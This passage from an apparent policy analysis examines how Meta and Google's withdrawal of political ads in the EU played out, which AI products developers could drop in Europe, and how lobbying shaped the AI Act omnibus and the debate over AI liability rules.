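Who Targets Me's *The AfD are the biggest winners of the EU’s political ad regulation* (2026) argues that the withdrawal helped the far right. Before the 2025 federal election, the far-right AfD accounted for only 2.75% of German spending on political ads on the large platforms, while the Greens spent about ten times as much. The AfD therefore lost less when the ads stopped, and it already reached many voters through unpaid posts. The spending figures show which parties relied on ads, but not how many votes they lost without them. AlgoSoc's *What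 data reveals about Meta and Google’s political ad ban* (2025) points out that research finds rather small effects of political advertising. In Hungary, the ban took a campaign tool from the ruling party, Fidesz. According to Liberties, Fidesz was the largest advertiser there and, with its allies, spent about €4.3 million on Meta and Google ads in the 2024 European campaign.

Political advertising became less transparent in the first months. Google deleted seven years of records of European political ads. AlgoSoc then tracked 65 campaigns in the October 2025 Dutch election, and only 43 reported which media they had used.

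The withdrawal did not remove all liability, because a platform that bans political ads still has to find them. The Irish Times' *Politician advertisements continue on Meta despite ban introduced last year* (2026) found politicians' ads still running in September 2026. Alliance4Europe's *The Enforcement Gap* (2026) described failures to enforce the bans during Hungary's election that April. The regulation still applies to the ads a platform misses, so L is above zero. Google did not face this problem after it closed Google News in Spain, because it controlled the service and could easily remove newspapers from it.

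In November 2026 the European Commission invited interested parties to discuss how to clarify the rules on political advertising and make compliance easier (*Implementation dialogue on the application of the Political Advertising Regulation*, 2026). The regulation already required a review, so the platforms' withdrawal may not have prompted the invitation. Who Targets Me saw little interest in changing the law and doubted that the platforms would return even if it changed.

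### Which AI products a developer could drop

Google and Meta could drop political advertising because it earned little, they could separate it from the rest of their business, and few rivals would gain from its absence. Some AI products are like political advertising in these ways, while others are closer to web search, which Google kept running in Spain, Germany and France.

| AI product | Importance to a large developer | Can the developer remove it alone? | Closer to |
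|---|---|---|---|
| Answers about candidates and elections | Small | Yes | Political ads |
| Generated songs or copied voices | Small | Yes | Political ads |
| Models that anyone can download for free | Little direct revenue | Yes | Political ads |
| General chatbot subscriptions | Large | No | Web search |
| Coding agents and access for businesses | Large | No | Web search |

Google has already done what the first row describes, without a law requiring it. In 2024 it stopped its Gemini chatbot from answering many questions about elections, and few users probably cancelled a subscription because of it.

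A duty to pay for harm fits this pattern fairly well. If most claims came from one feature, such as a companion character for teenagers, a developer could remove that feature in Europe and keep the rest. The AI Act's safety duties apply to the model itself, so removing a feature would not end them. To avoid them, the developer would have to withhold the whole model and sell Europeans an older one while its rivals sold their best models there. Developers have delayed models in Europe, but such delays have become rare for the products that earn most of their money.

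### Changing the law instead of leaving

Industry pressure may lead to a weaker or later law more often than to withdrawal. Lobbying is cheap compared with leaving the market. Suppose a developer faces a duty that costs €60 million a year and can spend €10 million on a campaign with a 20% chance of removing it. The campaign's expected saving is €12 million in the first year, and the developer keeps its European revenue whether or not the campaign succeeds.

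The EU's recent record fits this account. The Commission withdrew the AI Liability Directive, and in November 2025 it proposed a "digital omnibus", a package of amendments that would postpone the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. Under the proposal, duties for uses such as hiring and credit could be delayed from August 2026 until December 2027, and duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices from August 2027 until August 2028. Stanciuc writes that the package legislators agreed on "thinned" the act and delayed a core part of it. The legislators also added a ban on AI tools that make fake nude images of people.

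In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, had called for a two-year pause. Few of them could plausibly have threatened to leave Europe, so companies do not need that threat to influence the law. It is harder to say how much their request mattered, because the technical standards companies needed to comply were late and the Commission had its own reasons to cut regulation after years of weak growth.

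Despite the pressure, the omnibus kept the August 2026 date for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models, and the Product Liability Directive survived. In October 2026 the European Parliament debated whether to bring back AI liability rules. Arba Kokalari, the centre-right member who had led Parliament's work on the omnibus, replied that the AI Act was already a full rulebook. Socialists and Greens wanted a new law, and even OpenAI's Sam Altman had floated a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted the law to cover the testing and development of AI, which would include experiments like those that led to that summer's break-ins.
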